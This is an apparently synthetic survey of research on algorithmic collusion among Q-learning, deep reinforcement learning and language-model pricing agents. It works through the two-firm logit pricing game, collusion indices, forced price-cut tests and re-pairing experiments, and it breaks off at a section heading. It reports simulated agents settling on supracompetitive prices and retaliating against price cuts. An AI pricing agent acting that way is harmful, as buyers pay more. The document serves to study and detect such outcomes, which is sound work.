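# Collusion and Herding Among AI Pricing and Trading Agents

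## Collusion, herding and the agents studied

Algorithmic collusion usually means high prices that arise when competing firms let software set their prices, without any agreement between their managers. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), a theoretical study of interacting pricing algorithms, dates the idea to around 2015. In 2015, algorithms already helped set the prices of about a third of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, according to an estimate reported in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024). A related worry in financial markets is that trading programs might hold back from competing with one another, or might all buy or sell at the same moment.

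A price can be called too high only by comparison with the price firms would charge if each simply pursued its own interest. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains the standard benchmark with an example in which two firms each choose a high or a low price. If both choose the high price, each earns 3. If both choose the low price, each earns 2. If they choose different prices, the firm with the low price earns 4 and the other earns 1. The low price earns more whatever the rival does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), so in a single round both firms choose it and earn 2, although both would have earned 3 at the high price. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by changing only its own choice. The price firms charge in this equilibrium is the competitive price, and any higher price is supracompetitive,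 whatever its cause.

### The two-firm pricing game

Real firms choose among many prices, and a small price difference moves some of the customers but not all of them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built their simulations on a game with both features, and much of the later work borrowed it, including most experiments with language models. Two firms sell similar products. Each period they set prices p₁ and p₂ at the same time, and the share of potential buyers who choose firm 1 is

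share₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

Economists call this logit demand. The 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25 measures how different buyers consider the products, and when it is smaller, buyers switch more readily to save a little. The 1 on its own represents the option of buying nothing, which has quality 0. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so a firm's profit per potential buyer is its price minus 1, times its share.

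The competitive price satisfies markup × (1 − own share) = 0.25. At a price of 1.473, each firm serves 47.1% of buyers, and 0.473 × 0.529 = 0.25. The term in brackets covers everyone the firm does not serve, because a firm that raises its price loses some customers to its rival and others who then buy nothing. A single owner of both firms would not mind customers switching between them, so only those who buy nothing matter and the equation becomes markup × (share who buy nothing) = 0.25. Its solution is the monopoly price, 1.925, which maximises the two firms' joint profit. At that price, buyers pay nearly half a unit more than at the competitive price, and the share who buy nothing rises from about 6% to 27%.

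| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| One firm undercuts the monopoly price | 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

The last row shows the incentive to undercut that makes collusion difficult. When its rival charges the monopoly price, a firm does best by cutting its own price to about 1.66, which raises its profit by 22% for that period and leaves the rival worse off than under open competition. The four profits rank in the same order as in Harrington's example, so a single round again ends at the competitive price.

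### When high prices can hold

When firms compete repeatedly, a price cut can be less profitable because the rival can respond in the next period. In a strategy called a grim trigger, both firms charge the monopoly price until one undercuts the other, then both charge the competitive price forever. Whether this deters a cut depends on how much a firm values later profit, which economists express as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.8, a dollar next period is worth 80 cents now, and a dollar in two periods is worth 64 cents.

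A firm that sticks to the monopoly price earns 0.3375 every period (a fourth decimal matters here), and the whole stream is worth 0.3375/(1 − δ). A firm that undercuts takes 0.4117 once and 0.2229 in each period afterwards, worth 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229/(1 − δ). Sticking is at least as good when

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.0742 / 0.1888 ≈ 0.39

Calvano and colleagues put the threshold for their baseline game at about 0.4. (In Harrington's four-number game the same formula gives (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 0.5.) Their simulated firms used a discount factor of 0.95, at which colluding is worth 6.75 and cheating 4.65. The punishment doesn't have to last for ever. One period at the competitive price lowers the cheating firm's profit by 0.109 in present value, which is more than the 0.074 it gained by cheating.

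This result shows only that collusion is possible. Charging the competitive price in every period is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, and the calculation does not determine which of the two outcomes a pair of algorithms will reach. The threat of punishment works only if firms notice price cuts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows in a similar model that firms must be more patient to sustain collusion when one has poorer market data than the other, because a firm that cannot reliably detect cheating cannot credibly threaten to punish it.

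Economists call such an arrangement tacit collusion when firms sustain it without any agreement or communication. In a trading market, the same idea applies to how much each trader buys or sells. Large orders move the price against the trader who places them, which is called price impact. Traders with the same private information can therefore earn more jointly if each trades less.

### The collusion index

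Researchers mostly report results on a scale that runs from 0 at the competitive benchmark to 1 at the joint-profit benchmark. For prices it is

index = (observed price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

If two firms both settle at a price of 1.70, the price index is (1.70 − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473), or 0.50. Each firm earns 0.3042, so the profit index is (0.3042 − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229), or 0.71. The profit index is higher because profit climbs steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. Firms halfway between the two prices therefore earn most of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring.

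The scale can also go above 1. Two firms that both charge 2.00 have a price index of 1.17 but a profit index of 0.96, because they charge more than the price that would earn them the most. A collusion index therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it measures prices, profits or, in trading studies, how heavily the agents trade (where a higher index means less trading).

The index measures where an outcome lies but not what keeps it there, whichever quantity is used to compute it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives an example that can be filled in with the profits above. Two firms both charge 1.81, which gives a price index of 0.75. In one version of this market, each firm copies the price its rival charged last period. In another, each firm adds 81% to its cost and ignores its rival. Both versions produce the same prices in every period.

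If one firm cuts its price by 10%, to 1.63, its profit rises from 0.328 to 0.367. If the rival keeps its usual 81% markup, the firm keeps that gain for as long as it holds the lower price. If the rival copies the cut and both prices stay down, each firm earns 0.283 from then on, less than the 0.328 it earned before. Only the market where the rival copies the cut has enforced collusion, a supracompetitive outcome in which rivals respond to a deviation in a way that makes it unprofitable. Telling the two markets apart requires this kind of forced-deviation test, which makes an agent depart from its usual action and measures how its rivals respond.

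Two firms' prices would move together even if neither firm meant to punish the other, so checking the records for this pattern cannot replace the experiment. If a rival cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.473, the other firm's most profitable price for the current period falls from 1.66 to 1.473, or 0.42 for each unit of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu put this ordinary response at between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. They count a response as punishment only when it exceeds that baseline.

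High prices can easily arise even when no seller punishes rivals for undercutting. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier work on revenue-management programs that leave competitors out of their demand estimates. Such a program underestimates how many customers a higher price drives away, so it charges too much, and two of them competing with each other can look like a cartel.

### Two definitions of collusion

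Economists disagree about whether that second kind of market should be called "collusion". Harrington's 2018 paper defines collusion narrowly, as strategies by which firms reward a rival for keeping to the high price and punish it for leaving, with supracompetitive prices as the result. Calvano and colleagues adopt this view because software that grossly fails to maximise profit would not last long in a firm. They argue that competition authorities should therefore worry less about high prices caused by such failures than about high prices among programs that optimise well.

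The broad definition appeared in 2024. Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn thought it premature to be precise, and proposed that algorithmic collusion is present when "supracompetitive outcomes are produced by learning algorithms without human design" to produce them. Harrington has put his name to both this definition and the narrow one. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses "collusion" in the broad sense. So do Bichler and colleagues, who also quote the argument that harm to consumers comes from the prices and not from whatever produces them. Keppo and colleagues add that language models are too opaque for anyone to verify the mechanism, and that the same is true of human executives.

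Some theoretical work has made it harder to rely on the narrow definition alone. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that firms using a simple learning algorithm can, with a probability above zero, lock into high prices permanently under strategies that contain no punishment, so a test that looks for punishment would not flag them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that an algorithm that reaches high prices without threats need not be a poor one that no firm would choose, and its argument covers broad families of reasonable algorithms.

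The broad definition makes sense from the buyer's side, since a buyer pays 1.81 whether or not a threat supports the price. The narrow definition is useful to anyone trying to bring the price down. In the market with the 81% markup, a firm that installs better software and undercuts its rivals will profit, and the high price will probably fall. In the market where firms copy each other, that firm would lose money by undercutting. A remedy that works in the first market may therefore do nothing in the second, which is a good reason to distinguish "supracompetitive" prices from "enforced" ones.

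One further case fits neither definition well. A seller commits to a high price, its rival responds with the most profitable price it can find, which is now fairly high too, and both earn more than they would under competition. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that an outsider cannot tell this seller from an ignorant one who charges a high price without knowing whether it is wise. He prefers to define competitive behaviour, one seller at a time. A seller meets his standard if, over a long run, it could not have earned noticeably more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another (for example, by charging 1.70 every time it charged 1.80). The committed seller and the ignorant one both fail this standard, and applying it does not require deciding whether either of them colluded.

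### Herding and correlated trading

Traders herd when they act alike because they copy one another. In the extreme case, an information cascade, they set aside what they know themselves and follow those who moved earlier. Correlated trading looks the same from outside but comes from shared models, data or signals. For example, ten programs might sell the same share within a minute. If nine of them sold because they saw the first one sell, they herded. If all ten sold because they ran the same model on the same news report, their trading was correlated, and each would have sold without the others. Hiding the traders' orders from one another would stop the herding but not the correlated trading. In both cases the price impact of the sales adds up, so the price moves much further than it would after any one sale. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a program that reacts to a falling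 price may be copying other sellers without seeing their orders.

Neither pattern is collusion. Colluding traders hold back to protect a joint profit, while traders who rush in the same direction usually worsen the price for each other. The problem of evidence is much the same, though, because a record of who sold when does not show why they sold.

### Three kinds of agent

Fixed-rule algorithms are the oldest and simplest kind. A person writes a rule, such as "charge one cent less than the cheapest rival, but never less than cost plus 5%", and the program applies it. A trading example is an order to sell a share once its price has fallen by a set amount. Anyone who can read the rule knows how the program will respond to a price cut. A rule that copies the rival's last price can enforce a high price even if its author never considered collusion.

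A reinforcement learner starts with no rule for choosing its price and learns by trying actions and repeating the profitable ones. Q-learning, the variety that dominates the research, keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation and revises one entry after every period. In Calvano and colleagues' baseline set-up, each of the two firms chooses among 15 prices and remembers both prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries, which take hundreds of thousands of periods to fill in by trial and error. Bandit algorithms, a simpler family, track how profitable each price has been and typically ignore what the rival charged. This difference matters because an agent has to observe a rival's price cut to punish it. Bichler and colleagues argue that bandit algorithms are closer to what sellers need in practice because they adapt faster, and that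 there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning for pricing.

A language-model agent is a general-purpose text model that a program calls repeatedly to choose prices or orders. In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, the model receives a fresh prompt each period with an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the cost per unit, a price ceiling, and up to 100 periods of past prices with the firm's own sales and profits. The model writes down plans and insights, then names a price. Because it has no memory between calls, the program pastes those plans and insights into the next prompt. The model needs no training period in the market because it can use what it learned when its developers trained it, very probably including textbook accounts of price wars. The wording of the prompt can also set the agent's patience, which for a Q-learning agent is a number in a formula. Keppo and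 colleagues make one agent far-sighted and another short-sighted by changing the time horizon in the prompt.

These categories can overlap. Tran and Yu further train small language models by reinforcement learning, in play against copies of themselves or against rivals that follow a fixed script. The agents also differ in how much an investigator can learn by inspecting them. Harrington hoped that collusion would be easier to prove among algorithms than among people, whose strategies stay in their heads. He suggested either reading the code or feeding the program data and watching the prices that come out. An investigator can read a fixed rule and, with some effort, a Q-learning table. A language model's written reasons may not match the causes of its choices, so the investigator has to feed it data and watch what it does.

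## Q-learning agents that set prices in simulation

Much of the evidence that pricing software can reach high prices without being told to comes from simulations of Q-learning. Christopher Watkins proposed the method in 1989 for a single decision-maker whose surroundings follow fixed rules, where a program that explores enough will eventually find the best course of action. A pricing agent, however, competes with another agent that is also learning, so its surroundings keep changing. No general theorem guarantees that two such agents will settle down, or that the strategies they settle on will be good. Researchers therefore run simulations and examine what the agents have learned.

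### How a Q-learning agent sets a price

In the two-firm pricing game, the state is the pair of prices the firms charged last period. The agent's action is the price it charges now, and its reward is its profit this period. The agent's table has a row for each of the 225 states and a column for each of the 15 prices. Each entry is the agent's estimate of its firm's total discounted profit if it charges that price in that state and afterwards always charges the price with the highest estimate. A firm's total discounted profit is 6.75 if both firms always charge the monopoly price, and 4.46 if both always charge the competitive price.

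In a typical period, the agent finds the row for last period's prices and charges the price with the highest entry. It then observes its profit and its rival's price, and revises the one entry it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next state)

The learning rate, α, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose that both firms charged 1.78 last period and that both now charge 1.93, which is close to the monopoly price and earns each of them 0.337. The agent's old value for this move was 5.0, and the highest entry in the row for its new state is 6.0. With a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, the new value is

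0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.337 + 0.95 × 6.0) = 4.25 + 0.906 ≈ 5.16

The other 3,374 entries do not change, including those for almost identical prices. The table stores prices as unrelated labels, so an update to the entry for 1.93 has no effect on the entry for 1.89.

An agent that always picked the price with the highest entry would never learn about prices that looked bad early on, so the agent picks some prices at random, less often as time goes on. Calvano and colleagues set the probability of a random price in period t at e^(−βt). In their main experiment β is 0.000004, so the probability is 100% at the start, 67% after 100,000 periods, and 2% after a million. The agent visits each entry about 20 times through random choice alone.

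This exploration loses profit on bad prices, and it also interferes with learning. While one agent chooses prices mostly at random, the other cannot learn how it responds to a price cut, because the random prices don't depend on the cut.

### The 2020 experiments

Calvano and colleagues spaced the 15 prices evenly from 1.43 (just below the competitive price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price). They tried every combination of 100 learning rates and 100 exploration decay rates, and ran 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions reached that point, after about 400,000 periods when exploration faded quickly and several million when it faded slowly. The average was 850,000 for settings in the middle of the range.

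The average final profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all these settings, and 0.85 in the main experiment. Prices almost always ended above the competitive level but seldom reached the monopoly level. In 28% of the main sessions, both agents settled on the same constant price, and in another 37% they settled on two different constant prices. In the rest, they moved through a repeating cycle of prices, usually two periods long. In about half of the sessions, each agent's final strategy was the most profitable reply to the other's. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both prices then climbed back. The researchers interpreted this pattern as punishment, but others have disputed that interpretation.

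They then changed the market in various ways, keeping the learning settings of the main experiment:

| Change to the market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| None (two firms, unit costs of 1, discount factor 0.95) | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| One firm's cost falls to 0.75 | 0.81 |
| One firm's cost falls to 0.50 | 0.76 |
| One firm's cost falls to 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Demand moves up and down at random | 0.70 to 0.80 |
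| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 0.16 |

Some of the drop with more firms comes from the method. A third firm expands the table from 3,375 entries to about 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, so the same amount of exploration visits each entry far less often. When the researchers let three agents explore more, the index rose to about 0.75. Older laboratory studies with human sellers often found tacit collusion between two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four. In some later experiments, though, people did about as well as the algorithms.

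Unequal costs reduce the index less than economists would expect. They would expect a larger reduction because firms with different costs have to settle both how high prices should be and who gets the larger share of the gain. The agents tended to favour the less efficient firm. Much of the lost profit arose because the low-cost firm did not expand and the high-cost firm did not shrink as much as they should have to maximise total profit.

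If the high prices are strategic, they should fall when firms care less about the future, because those firms have less reason to fear retaliation. The index fell steadily as the researchers lowered the discount factor, reaching 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35, where even a permanent return to competition would not deter a firm from undercutting the monopoly price. Much of that 0.16 could be rounding, because the competitive price falls between two of the 15 permitted prices, and the index would be about 0.12 if both firms charged the higher of the two. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, also earned only slightly more than this rounding would give them. Contrary to this prediction, the index rose a little at discount factors below 0.35, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.

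In an earlier study with the opposite result, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated Q-learning firms that choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. The firms produced less than the Nash quantity, which keeps prices up, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But the firms produced even less when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Calvano and colleagues therefore suspect that those agents had failed to learn a good strategy.

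### Alternating moves and auctions

In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had Q-learning agents take turns setting prices, so that each responded to a price its rival had already posted. Firms that change prices at the same time can easily misread each other. With only a few prices to choose from, the agents learned collusive equilibria in which the price stayed high. With more prices, they increasingly ended in cycles, in which they undercut each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price and the undercutting began again. The average price was still above the competitive level.

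The number of permitted prices matters less when firms set prices at the same time, as the result with 100 prices shows. *Learning to Charge More* proves that firms can lock into high prices with any number of firms and any finite list of prices, and gives an explicit lower bound on the probability that this happens.

Buyers in an auction benefit from low bids as sellers benefit from high prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) compares Q-learning agents in two auction formats. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, while in a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid. For an item worth 1 to each bidder, agents in the first-price auction came to bid 0.24 on average, far below what competing bidders should offer. They bid much higher in the second-price auction.

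The difference comes partly from how easy it is to find a profitable deviation by chance. Suppose both agents bid 0.24 and win half the time, so each earns 0.38 on average. In a second-price auction, any higher bid wins outright and still pays 0.24, for a profit of 0.76. In a first-price auction, a higher bid increases profit only if it is below 0.62, and increases it by a lot only if it is just above 0.24. An agent that tries bids at random will therefore discover much sooner in the second-price format that bidding higher is profitable.

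*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) warns auction platforms against rejecting first-price auctions on the basis of this result, because it rests entirely on Q-learning. Bidding systems on the large platforms mostly solve a different problem, how to spread a fixed budget over many auctions, and may not respond to the auction format in the same way.

### How long learning takes

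No market would stay the same for 850,000 periods, which last 97 years if firms change prices once an hour and 24 years if they change them every 15 minutes. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) takes the 15-minute interval from Amazon's pricing tool.

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined the algorithm in detail and found "no immediate reason for alarm". In the published version, they object that the agents take far too long to reach a collusive equilibrium for it to matter to a firm pursuing its own profit. At a discount factor of 0.95 per period, a profit 100 periods away is worth 0.6% of its face value. A firm that discounts the future this heavily would hardly run costly experiments for hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices at the end.

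Calvano and colleagues presented their result as a proof of concept and discussed the long learning time. They noted that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that in financial markets millions of periods could pass within days or even hours. They also suggested that firms could train their agents in a simulator before using them. To test trained agents against unfamiliar rivals, they paired agents from different sessions and let them continue learning. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Even so, this relearning took tens of thousands of periods, which at 15 minutes each would be about a year of real trading.

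Trained agents may also be easy to exploit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated Calvano and colleagues' simulation with 1,024 pairs of agents and computed the best possible long-run strategy against each agent once it had stopped learning. That strategy earned 17.5% more on average than the agents' own play, so a competitor with better software would have good reason to look for it. Calvano and colleagues had thought there was little scope for exploitation, because their agents lost only about 0.2% on average by not choosing the best reply.

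### Faster learning algorithms

Q-learning is slow because it revises one table entry at a time. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so learning about one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024) ran several such algorithms in the same pricing game, pairing each with a copy of itself for 50 runs. The deep learners played for 200,000 periods and the Q-learning agents for two million. The researchers counted a run as competitive if the two firms' prices were close together and the price index was below 0.05.

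| Algorithm | Price index | Profit index | Competitive runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0% |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.21 | 0.29 | 12% |
| Deep Q-network | 0.06 | 0.07 | 38% |
| Proximal policy optimisation, 15 prices | 0.05 | 0.07 | 40% |
| Proximal policy optimisation, any price in the range | 0.00 | −0.01 | 76% |

A deep Q-network is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The other two algorithms learn a rule that gives the probability of each price, so some experimentation is part of the rule. Deng and colleagues think this is why proximal policy optimisation comes closest to competition, because it is less likely to get stuck on a mediocre price that it never properly compared with the alternatives. The type of market also affected the results, and no run of any algorithm ended at the competitive price when each firm could supply only a limited quantity.

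Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a version of soft actor-critic in the same pricing game and found that collusive pricing could emerge within about 50,000 periods instead of a million. He attributes the speed to the algorithm's network, which generalises across similar prices, and to the way it learns where to experiment, trying more in unfamiliar situations and less where it already has a clearly better price.

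Frick's average profit index is about 0.30, and Deng and colleagues report 0.29 for the same type of algorithm, so the two papers largely agree on the outcome, but they cover different questions. Frick tested whether the high prices were enforced by making one trained agent undercut the other for a single period. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. In most of the others, the agent gained very little, typically a few hundredths of a percent.

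His average profit index of 0.30 is lower than the roughly 0.40 he calculates for firms that choose prices at random. Random pricing gives a high index because random prices are on average well above the competitive price. The evidence for collusion therefore comes almost entirely from the agents' responses to the price cut, in about a third of cases, rather than from their level of profit.

The results for proximal policy optimisation are harder to reconcile. Frick mentions that it reached profit indices above 0.80 within about 5,000 periods, by charging high prices whatever the rival did. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) also found that this algorithm and deep Q-networks can reach supracompetitive prices. Deng and colleagues ran proximal policy optimisation for 40 times as long as Frick's 5,000 periods, so the high prices may disappear with longer learning. A firm that switches from Q-learning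 to a deep learner still can't count on competitive prices.

Frick's speed-up doesn't fully resolve the objection about time either. If prices change once an hour, 50,000 periods take almost six years. Changing them every 15 minutes cuts this to about 17 months, provided that customers can respond to a new price that quickly. Frick also kept the earlier work's other simplifications, including identical firms and demand that never changes.

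### Whether firms would choose these agents

In most of these simulations, the researcher gives both firms the same algorithm with the same settings. Real firms choose their own software, and a setting that leads to high prices when every firm uses it might be a poor choice for any one firm. Calvano and colleagues raised this possibility in a footnote but did not resolve it.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) model the choice of settings as a game in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*. Two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learning agent, with ten possible values for each. That gives 1,000 combinations per designer and a million pairs. The agents then compete for 40,000 periods in a simpler market with seven prices, where the cheaper firm gets all the customers. A designer's score is its agent's average profit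 over all 40,000 periods, so mistakes made while learning lower the score.

In the only equilibrium, both designers chose a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and a 28% chance of a random price in every period. The resulting prices were erratic and only slightly above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, likewise finds that Q-learning agents do not collude if they keep experimenting enough. In all the pairs of settings that earned the most, one agent learned fast and experimented often, while the other learned more slowly, experimented less and took the larger profit.

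Carissimo and colleagues conclude that Q-learning agents can keep prices steadily high only if their designers coordinate the agents' settings, and that the law should treat such coordination as explicit collusion. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from their model, in which designers pay for every mistake their agents make. A firm that trains its agent in a simulator avoids many of those costs. A retailer also seems unlikely to post random prices more than a quarter of the time indefinitely.

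Luo and colleagues instead assume that firms can train their agents for free. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents and sorted the 1,000 strategies by how well each cooperated with its training partner and how well it held up against an opponent that tried to exploit it. Each firm then chose a type of strategy and how fast it would keep learning. The agents played against rivals they had not trained with for 10,000 periods, or about three months if each period lasts 15 minutes. When both firms had unit costs of 1, the profit index was about 0.50 in one equilibrium and 0.70 in another. So high prices can survive when each firm chooses for itself, at least if training costs nothing and the firms are alike.

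Collusion largely disappeared when the firms' costs differed modestly. When one firm's unit cost fell to 0.8, undercutting became more profitable for it, so it did best with a strategy that had learned to compete. The high-cost firm chose strategies that guarded against exploitation. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit index of 0.76 with a much larger cost gap, but their two firms could not choose their algorithms. Luo and colleagues assume that each firm knows its rival's costs, which real firms often have to guess. Still, few competitors have identical costs, so simulations of identical firms with identical software probably overstate how often Q-learning would lead to high prices in practice.

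## Whether Q-learning agents punish price cuts or learn high prices by error

The agents in these simulations may keep prices high by punishing price cuts, or they may have failed to learn that a cut would increase their profit. To find out which, researchers disturb trained agents and observe what follows, or use the agents' learned Q-tables to calculate what a different strategy would have earned.

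### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues let each pair of agents finish learning, then made one agent cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn it the most against the rival's current price. From the next period on, both agents followed their learned strategies again. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival responded by cutting its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then usually climbed back within five to seven periods.

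The results support calling this punishment. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it lowered the deviating firm's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average. After a small cut, both agents cut further, which would be odd if prices were merely drifting back to their earlier level. The learning settings that produced harsher responses also produced higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

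Some proposed remedies depend on the interpretation that agents keep prices high by punishing price cuts. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), for example, aims to detect and dismantle the agents' punishments instead of targeting high prices directly. Removing the punishments may not lower prices if something else keeps them high.

### Forced price rises

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on their 1,024 trained pairs, whose average price index was 0.67, and found the same pattern. After one agent was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, on average from about 1.78 to the competitive level. In 1,006 pairs (98.2%), both agents then returned to their earlier prices or price cycle.

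Next, they made one agent raise its price to the monopoly level, which a cartel would have no reason to discourage. Yet in 960 pairs the rival cut its price to about 1.51, and the same return followed. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already reported price wars after price rises. They also found that agents sometimes settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and then punish deviations from them.

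These results show that the agents have not learned to single out undercutting. They don't by themselves rule out punishment, because a grim trigger can respond to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase.

The return to high prices is weak evidence too. Once the agents stop learning, last period's two prices determine the next two, so a researcher can trace where each of the 225 possible price pairs leads. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, all 225 lead to the same resting pattern, so those agents would return to it after a cut, a rise or a random jump in both prices. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar figure, 92% of sessions, and taken it to mean that the agents can restart cooperation after any accident.

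Training makes prices return more often and faster after a forced deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices returned 99% of the time with trained agents, taking five periods, and 70% of the time, taking 14 periods, when the Q-tables were filled with random numbers. Because prices often return even between agents that have learned nothing, the return is weak evidence that trained agents have learned to punish price cuts.

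Two agents that return to the high price from any starting point can still be punishing price cuts. Suppose that firms can charge only a high price or a low one, and that each agent charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise. Game theorists call this strategy win-stay, lose-shift. Two such agents return to the high price within two periods from any starting point, and they answer every price cut with a period of low prices that makes the cut unprofitable. Always returning to the high price is therefore compatible with punishment, but the return after a price cut is not evidence of punishment, because the agents would return from any starting point.

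### A pair that only seems to punish

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel construct a pair of strategies that would pass the forced-cut test without enforcing the monopoly price. Each firm can charge only the competitive price or the monopoly price. Both charge the monopoly price unless firm A alone charged the competitive price in the previous period, in which case both charge the competitive price for one period.

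When firm A is forced to cut its price, it earns 0.368 in that period and 0.223 in the next, when both prices are low. Both firms then return to the monopoly price. With a discount factor of 0.95, those two periods are worth 0.580 to firm A, compared with 0.658 if it had not cut. The rival has apparently punished the cut, made it unprofitable and then resumed cooperation.

But neither firm reacts when firm B cuts its price. Firm B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338, while firm A went on charging the monopoly price. A test that forced only firm A to deviate would miss this, and an average over many pairs could miss it too.

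The example implies that a full test has to check every possible deviation by each firm. With two prices there are only 256 pairs of strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could examine them all. With 15 prices, the number of pairs has 530 digits.

### Longer deviations

Researchers can still check whether an agent could earn more against a particular partner without listing every strategy. A partner that has stopped learning is a fixed environment, so standard methods can calculate the agent's most profitable plan exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used this approach to calculate the average gain of 17.5% mentioned earlier.

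A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of the pairs. On average, it gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 in later periods. But a firm that could predict its rival's replies would have no reason to cut for one period and then return to its old strategy. It would choose its later prices with those replies in mind and keep deviating whenever that paid, as the best plans do. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing as profitably as possible, and only one pair consisted of two such agents.

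This seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that, in about half of their sessions, each agent's strategy was the most profitable reply to the other's. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier calculation considered only cases where an agent changed its price once from the pattern the agents had settled into, then returned to its learned strategy. Every such change can lose money even when a longer series of changes would be profitable.

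Differences in training explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs of agents under the original stopping rule, and these pairs could still have gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs are too few to show how common full equilibrium play is under that rule.

These agents therefore deter a brief price cut but not a well-planned series of them.

### New partners

An agent that has learned a general rule for punishing price cuts should still use it against a new rival. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (*Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, 2022) trained agents in a version of the game with 20 prices, then switched off learning and paired agents from separate training runs. The agents stopped colluding and played competitively. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a system learns the quirks of its training conditions (here, one particular rival) rather than something that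 works more widely.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with 2,000 random pairings in the 15-price game, and the average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Calvano and colleagues had also re-paired their agents but let them keep learning, so the agents could develop a new arrangement.

Re-paired agents did no better when both came from pairs that had settled on the same price (0.138). The loss therefore comes from how the agents respond to unfamiliar prices, not from a difference between their usual prices. Such a difference could have caused a loss even among agents that do punish, if each treated the other's usual price as a deviation.

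The agents also did badly against scripted opponents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with a grim trigger, which started at a high price and would have kept it unless undercut. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut it, and they never returned to cooperation. This is weaker evidence on whether the agents themselves punish, since an agent could punish its rivals' price cuts and still fail to recognise a rival that does the same. The agents' tables were large enough to hold a punishment strategy, since the researchers wrote two such strategies by hand into tables of the same size and both worked as intended.

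Giving the agents less information made their collusion more robust. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each agent see only its own last price, high prices survived a change of rival in some versions of the market. The agents had to rely on simpler patterns, which depended less on who the rival was. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* also reports high prices among agents that cannot respond to their rivals' past prices. An agent can hardly punish a price cut it never sees, so something other than punishment must be able to keep prices high.

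### High prices without threats

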